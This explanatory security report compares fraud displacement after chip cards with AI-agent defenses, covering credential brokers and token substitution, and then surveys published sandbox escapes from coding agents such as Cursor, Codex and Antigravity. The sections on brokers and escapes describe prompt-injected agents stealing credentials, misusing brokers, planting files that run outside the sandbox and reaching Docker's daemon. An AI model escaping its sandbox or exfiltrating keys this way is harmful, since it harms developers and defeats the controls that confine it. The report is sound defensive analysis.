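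Browsers, by contrast, accounted for fewer than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a record low, after years of hardening by their makers. The attacks that escaped a browser's sandbox that year all exploited the operating system or graphics hardware underneath, not the sandbox itself. The share of zero-days in products for organizations rose from 46% to 48%. This is weak evidence that hardened browsers drove attackers to appliances, because the change is small, flaws in operating systems increased as well, and Charrier and colleagues think attackers have become better at hiding their attacks on browsers. The shift may also reflect which groups were active that year, since companies that sell spyware concentrate on phones and browsers, and Chinese espionage groups on appliances.

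### Chip cards and remote purchases

Payment cards offer better evidence, because banks record fraud both where the defense works and where it doesn't. The magnetic stripe on an older card holds a fixed code, so a criminal who copies the stripe can make a working counterfeit. A chip uses a stored secret key to generate a new code for each payment, so a copied code won't work for the next one. Many countries also require a PIN, which protects a lost or stolen card. Neither measure protects remote purchases, such as online orders, where the buyer only types in the card's details.

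Criminals attacked the chip itself at first. Some early French chip cards used a fixed code, and Sullivan's *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* describes how fraudsters reprogrammed cards so that some payments would go through with any PIN. Between 2005 and 2008, French banks replaced these cards with ones that generate changing codes, and counterfeiting declined substantially. After that, criminals mostly used methods that avoided the chip.

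The United Kingdom introduced chip cards with PINs between October 2003 and early 2006. Fraud losses at UK retailers fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to the trade publication Electronic Payments International. Losses from remote purchases grew from £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008, as Sullivan reports from industry data. Losses from counterfeit cards also grew, from £97 million to £170 million. UK cards still had a magnetic stripe, and criminals used copies of it in countries whose terminals didn't read chips. Total card fraud peaked at £610 million in 2008, two years after the rollout ended.

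People were also buying far more online, so that alone doesn't show that the defense moved fraud without reducing it. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* gives industry figures in which remote fraud rose by 243% from 2001 to 2008, while online shopping rose by 524%. The comparison is imperfect because it starts well before chip cards arrived and the fraud figure includes telephone and mail orders. Card fraud overall also fell as a share of card spending, from 0.14% in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008, according to Electronic Payments International, even though the total in pounds increased.

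UK card fraud losses fell from 2008 to 2011, reaching £341 million. Sullivan credits two changes. More shops and cash machines in mainland Europe began to require chips, which left fewer places to use counterfeit cards. Online shops also adopted 3D Secure, which asks buyers for an extra PIN or password. In surveys of UK internet merchants, the share using it rose from 25% in 2007 to at least 59% in 2011. Fraud that had moved to remote purchases and foreign terminals declined once those channels had defenses too.

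Losses later rose again in pounds but stayed lower relative to spending. Douglas King of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, puts UK losses at £566 million in 2017, of which £409 million came from remote purchases. This was £7 for every £10,000 spent, about half the 2004 rate. Total losses alone therefore hide the progress made over a decade of defenses, while the fall in counterfeit losses to £24 million leaves out the remote fraud that made up most of the total.

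Australia's switch to chip cards shows how much the unprotected places matter. In 2013 and 2014, card networks there made shops without chip terminals liable for fraud, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to convert. King finds that counterfeit losses rose before that deadline, because counterfeits still worked at cash machines, and fell sharply in 2017. Meanwhile, remote fraud grew so much that the overall fraud rate roughly doubled, from 3.8 Australian dollars per 10,000 spent in 2010 to 7.5 in 2017.

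The United States switched to chip cards late, and its card networks adopted a similar liability rule in October 2015. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) uses a Federal Reserve survey of the card networks to compare 2015 with 2016. Between those years, the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. The table gives the paper's results, except for the 2015 remote rate, which comes from King.

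| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person, total | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| In person, per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote, total | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Remote, per $10,000 spent | $15.50 | $18.71 |
| All cards, per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 |

Remote fraud increased by $1.17 billion. If the remote rate had stayed at $15.50, growth in remote shopping alone would have raised losses to about $3.8 billion, which accounts for roughly a third of the increase. The other two-thirds, nearly $0.8 billion, came from the higher rate. In-person fraud fell by almost exactly that amount, so the figures are consistent with all of the prevented fraud having moved online. (Criminologists compare such changes with a ratio called the displacement quotient.)

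The match may be partly a coincidence, because remote fraud was already becoming more common before chip cards arrived. In two briefings for the Kansas City Fed, the economist Fumiko Hayashi (2025) calculated fraud rates for US debit cards from the Federal Reserve's own surveys. On large networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the rate for remote purchases rose from $14.30 to $16.90 per $10,000 between 2013 and 2015, then by less than $2 over the next two years. Hayashi had to assume that the surveyed banks' customers split their spending between shops and remote purchases in the same proportions as everyone else, and the calculation omits credit cards. Still, anyone who compares fraud rates only from 2015 onward will attribute to chip cards a rise that had already begun without them.

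Hayashi attributes the lack of a surge partly to American criminals having little need to move. Most US cards kept the magnetic stripe, and the large networks didn't require a PIN. Hayashi found that counterfeit fraud on debit cards on those networks fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 by 2021. Fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled, from $1.60 to $4.50. On the smaller networks, which traditionally require a PIN, counterfeit fraud dropped to $1.70. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was around 10 cents in local currency.

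The magnetic stripe is a plausible reason that counterfeit cards persist, since a criminal can damage the chip on a counterfeit card so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. A commentator in the Atlanta Fed's *Counterfeit Cards Persist* (2025) blames the stripe but admits to having no data that would prove it. If this explanation is right, the US lost much of the chip's benefit by keeping the stripe in use alongside it. An agent's owner could make the same mistake by installing a credential broker but leaving the original key in a file that the agent can read.

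Fraud losses also moved from card issuers to shops. Under the 2015 rule, a shop without a chip terminal became liable for counterfeit fraud that the card's issuer used to cover. By 2021, for every $10,000 of in-person debit spending on the large networks, shops were losing $7.90 to fraud and issuers were losing $4.30. The issuers' rate had fallen since 2015, so a bank that looked only at its own losses would have judged the chip a success, even though the total rate of in-person fraud had risen.

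## Token substitution and credential brokers in their designers' documents

A credential broker lets an agent use a credential without holding it, much as a chip card can make a payment without giving up the key inside it. In *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, which describes LangChain's broker, Loganathan (2026) argues that an agent needs "the effect of the credential" and not the credential itself. Companies that offer brokers have published a lot about how the brokers should work but very little about how often they fail, so their documents are mainly useful for finding out where each design puts the risk.

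Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of token substitution for agents in *GOEX*. They built GoEx, a program that carries out actions chosen by a language model, and assumed that neither the model nor an outside company hosting it could be trusted with secrets. They suggested giving the model a "symbolic credential", such as a dummy API key. The real keys stay in a vault on the user's device, and GoEx takes out only those that a task seems to need. It chooses them by searching the user's prompt for the names of services, so a request to send a Slack message releases the Slack key but not the bank's.

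Because a search for names doesn't account for meaning, even a prompt telling the agent to stay away from the bank could release the bank's key. GoEx also hid secrets from the model better than from the code the model generated. For Slack, it put the credential file in the container where that code ran, so hostile code could have read it. Later brokers keep the secret out of the container.

### One API call through a broker

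Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines on the developer's computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how a proxy outside the virtual machine acts as the broker. Suppose the agent has to submit a change to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub.

| Step | What happens | Who can see the real key |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The developer saves a GitHub key in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords. | The developer and the programs that manage the key |
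| Starting the agent | The sandbox gives the agent a placeholder. | Nobody inside the sandbox |
| Sending the request | The agent addresses a request to GitHub, with the placeholder where the key would go. | Nobody inside the sandbox |
| Checking the destination | The proxy checks that the network rules allow the site and that the key is meant for it. | The proxy, once it looks up the key |
| Inserting the key | The proxy writes the real key into the request's header and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. | The proxy and GitHub |
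| Returning the reply | GitHub acts on the request, and the proxy passes the reply to the agent. | GitHub, and also the agent if the reply repeats the key and the proxy doesn't remove it |

The proxy leaves the placeholder unchanged in requests to any other site. In a five-minute test by Khan (2026), an agent in one of these sandboxes made dozens of authenticated calls to Anthropic's API, although a search of its environment variables, where programs often look for keys, found nothing. The test was small and covered ordinary use, but it shows that an agent can do a lot with a key it never sees.

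On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker stores secrets in a file, and any program with permission to read the file can take them. For secrets that developers set up themselves, the proxy replaces the placeholder only in chosen request headers, never in the request body. Without that limit, a prompt injection could make the agent post the placeholder in a public comment on an approved site, and the proxy would replace it with the real key.

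The proxy also searches replies for these self-configured secrets and masks any it recognizes, including some encoded forms. Docker warns that this can't guarantee secrecy, because a service might split a secret across several fields or return it through a channel the proxy doesn't inspect.

Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely explains that a proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can insert a key. A broker that does this can have the same weaknesses that Durumeric and colleagues found in interception products. The guide suggests instead giving the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. This avoids the decryption, but someone has to provide a tool for each service.

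For SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign code, Docker has an option that never puts the private key into a request. A program on the developer's computer keeps the key and signs whatever the sandbox sends it. The agent can't copy the key, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature.

### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic moved to a broker after trying a simpler design. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service, Managed Agents, in which the agent's code and credentials shared one container. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

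In the new design, Anthropic keeps credentials for outside tools in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy receives a pass tied to the current session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call. The credential never reaches Claude or the software that runs it. The session pass becomes a target for theft, though it should be less useful to an attacker than the credential if it works only through the proxy and only for that session.

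For code repositories, Anthropic instead uses the repository's access key to copy the code when the sandbox starts, then sets up git, the version-control program, so the agent can send and fetch changes without handling the key. The post doesn't explain where the key is kept after that. This matters because git can store a key as plain text in a settings file, where any program in the sandbox could read it.

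Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a later feature that works much like Docker's. The sandbox holds a placeholder, and the service attaches the real key at the network edge for domains the developer allows. OpenAI documents the same arrangement for the sandboxes it hosts.

### A personal detail on its way through an agent

Personal details are harder to protect than API keys. A developer knows the API key in advance and can give it to the broker, but a customer's account number arrives inside an email or an invoice, so a program has to find it first. The agent may also need to reason about the person or company the account number belongs to.

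Ma, Wu and Yan (2026), in *BodhiPromptShield*, describe a system that replaces such details before the model reads them. One of their examples is an assistant that handles expense claims. If a user submits a scanned invoice showing a supplier's account number, the number takes this route:

1. Software extracts the text from the image. The user, that software and BodhiPromptShield can all read the number.
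2. A detector looks for sensitive details. If it misses the number, every later component can see it.
3. BodhiPromptShield replaces the number with a random placeholder and records the pair in a table. Anyone who can read the table can see the number.
4. The model reads the claim, looks up the company's expense policy and saves a plan to memory. The model, the search system, the memory and the logs receive only the placeholder.
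5. The model calls the expense tool and supplies the placeholder. BodhiPromptShield checks that this is an authorized place to restore the number and puts it back. The tool can now see it.

The tool's reply can expose the number again. Belt built a similar system for security testing and reports in *Credential-Blind Agentic Pentesting* that almost every tool reprints the credential it has just used. The system therefore scans each result before the model reads it.

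If the system restores the number while the model is still planning, the number enters the memory and logs after all. Belt uses the same placeholder for the same person or machine throughout a session so that the model can keep track of them, but acknowledges that the model's provider can learn from the repeated placeholders how those people and machines are connected.

### BodhiPromptShield's design and its test results

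Ma and colleagues list what each part of their placeholder system should prevent and which risks it leaves. The table below summarizes their design claims, which are not measurements.

| Part of the design | Intended control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Each is random and contains no part of the real value. | Leaked session records may let someone link placeholders to each other. |
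| Placeholder table | The system keeps it away from prompts, search indexes, memory and ordinary logs. | Anyone who reads part of the table learns the values in that part. |
| Separation between tasks | Each session or task gets a new set of placeholders. | If the system reuses a set, an observer can recognize the same person across tasks. |
| Restoration boundary | Only an authorized tool or a final processing step can restore a value. | Someone who steals the restoration credentials can restore values too. |
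| Audit log | It records every restoration, normally without the real values. | It helps people detect misuse afterward but can't stop an attacker who controls the computer. |

The researchers also ran simulated attackers against a reference version of the table. An attacker with only the placeholders or the audit log recovered nothing. One who read half of a session's table recovered half of its values. One who stole a session's credentials recovered every value from that session and none from others. One who stole the master secret, on which the separation between sessions depends, recovered everything. These results follow almost directly from the design. They show how far each kind of break-in would spread, but not how hard it would be to steal the master secret from a working system.

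The measured results instead show how well the system keeps personal details away from the agent. In 300 documents containing personal information, the best detector left 7.4% of exact identifiers exposed, compared with 52.2% for Presidio, Microsoft's tool for the same job. The detector that BodhiPromptShield uses by default left 56.3% exposed. On 493 records of agents at work, the best detector left 1.8% exposed, about the same as a simpler rival method. The best detector also removed a fifth to a quarter of the text that wasn't sensitive.

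Delaying restoration reduced the exposure of protected values. In 200 agent tasks, 51.0% of these values were readable in the text given to the agent when the system restored them during planning, compared with 1.6% when it waited. That difference is built into the design, so the agent's output before the final restoration is a better test. It contained 4.8% of identifiers with early restoration, 2.7% with late restoration and 13.7% with no protection. On a three-point helpfulness scale, late restoration scored 2.26, early restoration 2.15 and an unprotected agent 2.42. The paper describes late restoration as reducing helpfulness by 0.11 points, which contradicts these scores, and the difference between early and late restoration is small enough to be chance.

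Hiding a name doesn't necessarily hide the facts about a person. Human readers judged that they could still learn a sensitive fact from the protected text in 24% to 53% of cases, depending on the method, compared with all cases when the text was unprotected. The sample was small, with 17 items per method. In another test, a simulated attacker tried to pick a removed value from four candidates and was right 64% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

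The system did not stop prompt injection, and Ma and colleagues don't present it as a defense against such attacks. Of 74 attacks that tried to send a user's data to an attacker, 74.3% succeeded against an unprotected agent and 63.5% succeeded when the system restored values only for recipients the user had named. With so few attacks, the difference could be chance. According to the paper, a successful attacker usually gets a placeholder instead of the real value. This protection depends on the detector, which is therefore part of the trusted computing base and something attackers can target. One way of disguising text got past the default detector 99.7% of the time and the best detector 0.8% of the time, but another got past the best detector 28.2% of the time.

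### How the payment industry treats vaults

Payment companies were replacing card numbers with placeholders long before language models could use tools. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for card data, warns in its *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011) that the vault holding the real numbers "often presents the most attractive target for attackers". The Council advises that a vault may need stronger protection than its standard requires for other systems that hold card numbers.

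Under the guidelines, a system that holds only placeholders may fall outside the security standard, but only if it is isolated from the vault and can't exchange a placeholder for a card number. Anything connected to the exchange process stays within the standard. By analogy, an agent's sandbox would stay within it, because the agent can send a placeholder to the broker and have the broker use the real key.

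The Council calls placeholders that can themselves be used to make payments "high-value tokens". It warns that they may be worth as much to a criminal as the card number, even if nobody can recover the number from them. A broker's placeholder can likewise be very valuable to an attacker who controls the agent. For high-value tokens, the Council recommends extra controls to detect and prevent fraud. It also notes that some systems can slow down or reject abnormal requests to the vault.

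The PCI Security Standards Council's *Tokenization Product Security Guidelines* (2015) add that sharing one vault among several customers raises the risk that a breach will expose all of their data. They recommend restricting access by job role, protecting backups as well as the vault itself, and managing encryption keys inside secure hardware. Both documents are guidance, so they are better evidence of what the industry worries about than of how often attackers breach vaults.

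The designers' documents also describe a way to remove risk instead of moving it. An irreversible token cannot be turned back into a card number, so it needs no vault to restore the number. BodhiPromptShield has an equivalent mode, which replaces a name with a label such as "person 1" and keeps no record of the original. With the best detector, agents using these labels scored 2.21 for helpfulness, close to the 2.26 for agents using placeholders that the system could restore. Irreversible replacement works for a task such as summarizing a complaint, but an agent that has to pay a supplier needs the real account number.

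### Theft from a broker and misuse of it

An attacker can still steal a broker's secrets or, through a prompt-injected agent, use the broker as a confused deputy. Misuse is often less damaging than theft, though a single permitted request can delete a database. A thief can use a copied key from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it. An attacker who misuses the broker has to keep control of the agent, can do only what the broker permits, and may leave a record in its logs.

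How much theft risk a broker adds depends on where it runs. Docker's local broker runs on the developer's computer, where the key would probably have been anyway, so the main added risk comes from the new software that handles the key. A hosted broker may hold keys for thousands of agents. Anthropic's deployment guide lists keeping credentials in "one secure location" as an advantage, but this is true only if that location is better protected than the agents were. The products the guide suggests for this job include LiteLLM, which attackers have targeted.

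The designers' documents describe four main ways to limit these risks.

| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on misuse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A stolen key can do less. | The agent can do less harm. | Someone must work out what each task needs, and tasks fail if the permissions are too narrow. |
| Destination lists | The broker won't send a key to an unlisted site. They don't help once someone has broken into the broker. | The agent can use a key only at listed sites. | The lists need upkeep, and they block work that requires a new site. |
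| Short-lived credentials | A stolen credential soon expires, unless the thief can also renew it. | Little, because the broker renews the credential while the agent is working. | Another service has to issue credentials, stay available and be protected. |
| One broker per user | A break-in exposes one user's keys. | One user's agent can't use another's keys. | There are more brokers to update and monitor. |

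#### Narrow permissions

Only narrow permissions do much to limit misuse of a credential at an approved site. If the GitHub key can read code but not change it, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can't use the key through the broker to insert a backdoor. Anthropic is wary of relying on narrow permissions, because that means assuming Claude can't do much with a limited key, and Claude keeps becoming more capable. That is a good reason to add a broker, but the key's permissions matter just as much once the broker is in place.

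Choosing the right permissions takes work. Patil and colleagues note that people can choose them by hand for each type of action, which gives strong guarantees, or a model can choose them, which covers more situations. They left how best to combine the two approaches as an open problem.

#### Destination lists

A destination list protects a key only if the list is specific. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* lets developers restrict a secret to named hosts or make it "unrestricted". According to Anthropic's technical reference, the service inserts an unrestricted secret for any site that the sandbox's network rules allow. Pluto Security, which reviewed Managed Agents, reports that those rules allow the whole internet by default. If a developer chose "unrestricted" for a key and kept the default network rules, the broker could send the real key to an attacker's server.

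Broad lists cause a milder form of the same problem. Docker warns that its default network rules allow every address ending in googleapis.com, which covers many services besides AI. An attacker may also have an account at an approved site, and the agent could then send data there without breaking any destination rule. LangChain's broker can limit a key to certain parts of a site, which helps, but someone has to know which parts each task will need.

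#### Short-lived credentials

LangChain's broker can request a temporary credential from the customer's own login service when the agent contacts a site. The long-lived secret stays in the login service, which moves the most valuable target one step further from the agent. If the login service doesn't respond properly, the broker rejects the agent's request. This is safer, but an outage in the login service will also stop the agents.

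The broker also has to keep each temporary credential for a while, or it would need a new one for every request. When Docker's broker fetches a service key from a password manager, it keeps the key for 55 minutes by default. Developers can have it fetch the key for every request instead, which shortens the exposure but makes each request depend on the password manager.

#### One broker per user

Each computer has its own local Docker broker, but all sandboxes on that computer can use the broker's service secrets unless the developer limits them to one sandbox. A prompt-injected agent working on a hobby project could therefore use a key meant for the developer's job. Hosted brokers can separate their customers' vaults, as the Council recommends, but BodhiPromptShield's simulated attacks suggest that this separation may not help if every vault depends on the same master secret.

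### Is there nothing left to steal?

Some descriptions of brokers overstate what the designs can do. Collabnix, a technology community site, writes of Docker's sandbox that "There is nothing to exfiltrate because there is nothing there". Belt approvingly repeats a similar slogan about another broker: "you cannot steal what was never there".

A credential broker can keep a key out of the sandbox, but developers often leave other copies within the agent's reach. Docker's usual setup shares the project folder with the sandbox, and Anthropic's deployment guide warns that even read-only access to a project can expose passwords and API keys in its settings files. Docker also has an option that turns off placeholders for some logins and sends the real credential into the sandbox. A developer who adopts a broker therefore has to find and remove the old copies, and should replace any key that an agent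 may already have read.

The claim is also wrong about everything the key gives access to. An article on Docker's website explains that the sandbox limits where the consequences of an agent's actions occur, not what the agent does inside it. A request sent through the broker takes effect outside the sandbox, at the service that receives it. If the developer's GitHub key gives read access to fifty private projects, a prompt-injected agent can read all fifty through the broker and copy them to any destination the network rules allow, even though the key stays in the keychain.

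## Sandbox boundaries in published vulnerability reports

An agent can affect things outside its sandbox without sending any request, by leaving a file that another program on the computer later runs. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarizes seven ways out of the sandboxes of popular coding agents, and four of them work this way. The researchers published the series in July 2026 for Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring developers' computers.

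### Three layers of a sandbox

Cohen and colleagues divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with the files it wrote.

Vendors usually offer settings that limit an agent's ability to run commands and write files. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a read-only mode in which it can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Users can also choose which folders Codex may write to. It is harder to offer a setting that controls what other programs do with those files, because that depends on what else is installed on the computer.

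Suppose the coding agent from the earlier examples can write only in the project folder. Later, the developer opens the project in a code editor. The editor's Python extension looks in the folder for the program that should run the project's code, and starts it. If an injection has caused the agent to tamper with that program, the attacker's code now runs on the laptop, outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in the code editor Cursor.

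A rule about the agent's process (its running program) can't prevent this, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits only to that process and any process it starts. The editor started the Python extension, so it runs with the developer's full permissions. The agent wrote only where it had permission to write. The extension is a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler, because it uses the developer's authority to carry out instructions from whoever last changed the file.

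Software projects have for years contained such files, which tell a computer how to build, test and launch the code. Cohen and colleagues argue that developers' tools still assume people write these files and review them in the usual way. A developer who inspects a project before giving it to an agent no longer knows what is in it an hour later, because the agent may have changed the files.

### Seven findings in four products

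The researchers tested Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

| Product | Component and its role | Kind of failure | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Python extension, which looks for the program that runs the project's code | Project files that act as code | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git extension, which scans the project's version history | Project files that act as code | Fixed |
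| Cursor | Hook runner, which runs a project's own commands at set points in the agent's work | Project files that act as code | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Task runner, which carries out a project's routine jobs | Project files that act as code | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | Sandbox rules on macOS, which allow anything they don't forbid | Incomplete list of forbidden operations | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
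| Codex | List of commands that need no approval | Trust in a command's name | Fixed, and OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service, which creates containers | Privileged service within the agent's reach | Cursor fixed it, but OpenAI didn't treat it as a bug |

The Codex command list failed because it allowed a command that sounds as if it only reads files, though some options make it do more. Checking the whole command would have helped there, but it isn't always enough. Docker describes an earlier Cursor flaw in which hostile text led the agent to change what an otherwise harmless command would do. The developer then saw an accurate prompt and approved the command, and the attacker's code ran. Cursor has fixed that flaw too.

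Cohen and colleagues mark five of the seven findings as fixed, which makes the situation look slightly better than it is. For the Docker finding, they cite Cursor's fix. In a separate post, *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All*, Pillar Security says Codex has the same exposure and sums up the response as "not intended, but not a bug either".

Google classed both Antigravity findings as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. It said that to exploit the flaw in the sandbox rules, an attacker would have to trick the developer or rely on the developer trusting a project that contains an injection. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either vulnerability, and Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned project is the everyday risk that coding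 agents introduce.

Pillar has the stronger argument for developers who often use agents on other people's code. Setting up an unfamiliar open-source project is an ordinary job for a coding agent, and it requires the developer to trust the project to some extent. Google's reasoning fits a team whose agents work only on its own reviewed code. Settling the matter would require figures on how often developers open hostile projects, and neither company has published any.

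### Privileged services on the same computer

Docker runs software in *containers*, which package a program with everything it needs and partly isolate it from the rest of the computer. Other programs send requests to a background service, which creates the containers and needs broad control over the computer to do so.

A sandbox might block every file outside the project folder but let the coding agent send requests to this service. The agent then can't open the developer's private files itself, but it can get the service to access them. Cohen and colleagues write that a sandbox like this "moves the boundary to the daemon API". A daemon is a background service, and its API is the set of requests it accepts.

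The safety of the private files now depends on which requests Docker's service refuses. The service takes requests from developers, who are entitled to use their whole computer, so there is little reason for it to refuse one that reaches outside the project. It also can't reliably distinguish a developer's request from one that an injected agent sends under the developer's account. The service has therefore become part of the sandbox's trusted computing base, even if the people who wrote the sandbox's rules never examined it.

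Developers may not know that their sandbox has a hole. An entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail*, describes a Cursor flaw that is probably the one Pillar found. It affected only Macs with Docker's desktop program and a related tool installed, though the sandbox and its rules were the same on other Macs. On the affected machines, an agent in the sandbox could read and change files throughout the developer's home folder and run commands outside the sandbox.

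The sandbox lowers the risk by blocking injections that only try to open the private files directly. The files still aren't fully protected, because an attacker who knows about the service can use it to reach them. The sandbox didn't create this danger, since an unconfined agent could also have used the service, but such an agent had no need to because it could open the files directly.

Besides Docker, Cohen and colleagues list package managers, tools for cloud accounts, build services and local databases as services that may act for an agent. Each has different powers, so a sandbox designer would have to examine each one to know what the agent can do through it.

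A designer can avoid much of that work by cutting the connection. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes how a sandbox tool called ai-jail used to connect Docker's service to every sandbox automatically. After a user reported that this gave the agent effective control of the whole computer, the developer released a version that connects Docker only on request. This closes the path for users who leave Docker off, but those who turn it on still face the original risk.

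The alternative is to put a filter between the agent and the service and let only safe requests through. That would let more people use Docker with their agents, but somebody would have to write rules for a large and changing set of requests, and the filter would be one more component to attack.

### Vercel Sandbox's network filter

A report on the cloud company Vercel shows that a permitted website can have the same role as a local service. The company's product Vercel Sandbox runs code for customers' agents on Vercel's computers.

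In its announcement of a hacking challenge, Vercel (2026) describes the product's two boundaries. Each sandbox is a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own copy of the Linux kernel. A network filter checks outgoing connections against the customer's list of permitted destinations. Vercel assumes the code in the sandbox is fully hostile, so it runs the filter on the host, the physical computer underneath, where that code can't alter it or switch it off.

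In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a way around the filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how an agent could exploit the way an approved server handles digital certificates to make that server contact an attacker's server and send it data. The sandbox itself connected only to the approved server, so its traffic broke none of the filter's rules.

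AIR calls this a flaw in Vercel's filter, but it is the approved server that contacts the attacker. The server acts as a confused deputy that can connect to places the sandbox cannot. Vercel had warned about this in general terms two months earlier, when Tuttle (2026) wrote on the company's website, in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, that the practical boundary includes "every intentionally permitted destination". A customer who adds a site to the list is trusting it not to pass data on, and usually has no way to check.

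Vercel didn't immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, and its response is known only through AIR. Niv Hoffman, a co-founder of AIR, told Smalley that Vercel needed time to find a patch because it was unclear how to make one. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out, and the flaw appeared to have existed for a long time.

Tuttle explains that for most permitted connections the filter reads only the name of the site and passes the rest along still encrypted. Vercel therefore avoids the problems that Durumeric and colleagues found in products that decrypt traffic, but the filter can't examine what those connections carry. Decrypting more traffic would let the filter inspect more, but it would also expose more secrets to an attacker who broke into it.

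Other sandboxes have leaked through different services. In *Cracks in the Bedrock*, Hadad (2026) found that data could leave Amazon's AgentCore sandbox through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, even in a mode meant to isolate the sandbox from the network. Vercel's filter checks those lookups too. OpenAI's agents, as mentioned earlier, got out through a shared service for software packages.

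### From a proven path to a real attack

A working demonstration proves that an attack path existed in the version the researchers tested. Vendors have also confirmed most of the flaws described here, so the evidence that these flaws existed is strong. Vercel's challenge, which offered up to $50,000 per report, set a high standard of proof by paying only for live demonstrations.

The demonstrations are much weaker evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed. For the Docker finding, Pillar Security gave the agents explicit instructions because that was easiest to reproduce. The company argues that the same text hidden in a project's documentation would work by prompt injection. It sometimes would, but most injections failed in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. A real attacker has to get the model to follow the injected instructions before they can exploit the hole in the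 sandbox.

The number of findings also isn't a reliable way to rank products. Cursor appears in four of Pillar's seven findings, and a team at Cato AI Labs found two more flaws in its sandbox. But The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) notes that, according to Cursor's maker, more than half of the Fortune 500 use the product. Researchers have good reason to study such a popular tool, so the count partly reflects how hard they looked, as it does with antivirus engines.

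Some researchers also have a commercial interest in their findings. Pillar sells a product that records which files an agent wrote and which programs later ran them, and its findings make such a product look like the natural remedy. The flaws are real, since the vendors accepted them, but this interest is a reason to be careful with the broader conclusions. Cohen and colleagues overstate the case when they write that an agent that can write what other systems later read "was never sandboxed in the first place". If the sandbox keeps the agent from reading the developer's private files directly, an attacker must still find a program that will run the agent's file and wait for it to do so.

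Vulnerability reports also leave out failed attempts, so readers can't calculate attack or escape rates from them. The few negative results are brief. Vercel mentions that its chief technology officer had an AI model without safeguards try to break out of Vercel Sandbox, and that it studied the system at length but didn't escape. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the security company Escape, describes tests in which agents escaped misconfigured containers but never hardened ones. If that holds more widely, many escapes result from careless setup, which owners can correct without buying anything.

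### What sandbox designers can change

#### Deny by default

A sandbox can block everything except listed exceptions, or allow everything except what it lists as forbidden. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything by default, so its designers had to think of every dangerous feature of the operating system. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex uses the same Apple technology but blocks everything by default. If Apple adds a new feature, Codex's sandbox blocks it until someone makes an exception.

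Denying by default removes attack paths without adding a component, but legitimate work fails until someone lists what it needs. It also doesn't protect against a bad exception, as the flaw in Codex's list of approved commands showed. The Apple technology can only turn network access on or off, so a developer who wants to allow only a few sites has to add a proxy, which is a new component.

Designers can apply the same idea to files. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* lists files that the company's coding agent may never change, whatever the user's settings. These include files that run when a developer opens a command line. The code editor Zed lets an agent ask the user for extra permissions, but not for permission to change Git's internal files, because commands stored there run outside the sandbox. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* keeps some editor settings read-only inside a project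 that the agent can otherwise edit.

These rules close one attack path for each file they cover. But inside a folder where the agent can otherwise write freely, they are again a list of forbidden files that someone has to keep complete. Cursor had rules to protect Git's files, and Pillar found a way around them that worked because the rules matched files by location.

#### Fewer reachable services

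Disconnecting a service removes a path, as it did for ai-jail's users. When the agent needs the service for only part of a job, the owner can disconnect it afterward. Tuttle suggests letting a sandbox install software packages during a trusted setup phase, then cutting off the package service before any code written by the agent runs. If the coding agent's developer had done this, an injection that arrived later couldn't have used the package service to send data out. But the agent also couldn't have installed another package if it had needed one halfway through the job.

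#### The same rules for helper programs

Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs, such as the editor's Python extension, under the same limits as the agent where possible. This is the most direct answer to files that act as code, because a tampered program would still run but could do no more than the agent could.

Running helper programs inside the sandbox removes an attack path and needs no new kind of component, but the existing sandbox then has to confine software that wasn't designed for it. Some helpers will break. For example, a Git extension that sends code to a shared server needs the developer's login, which the sandbox is meant to keep from the agent.

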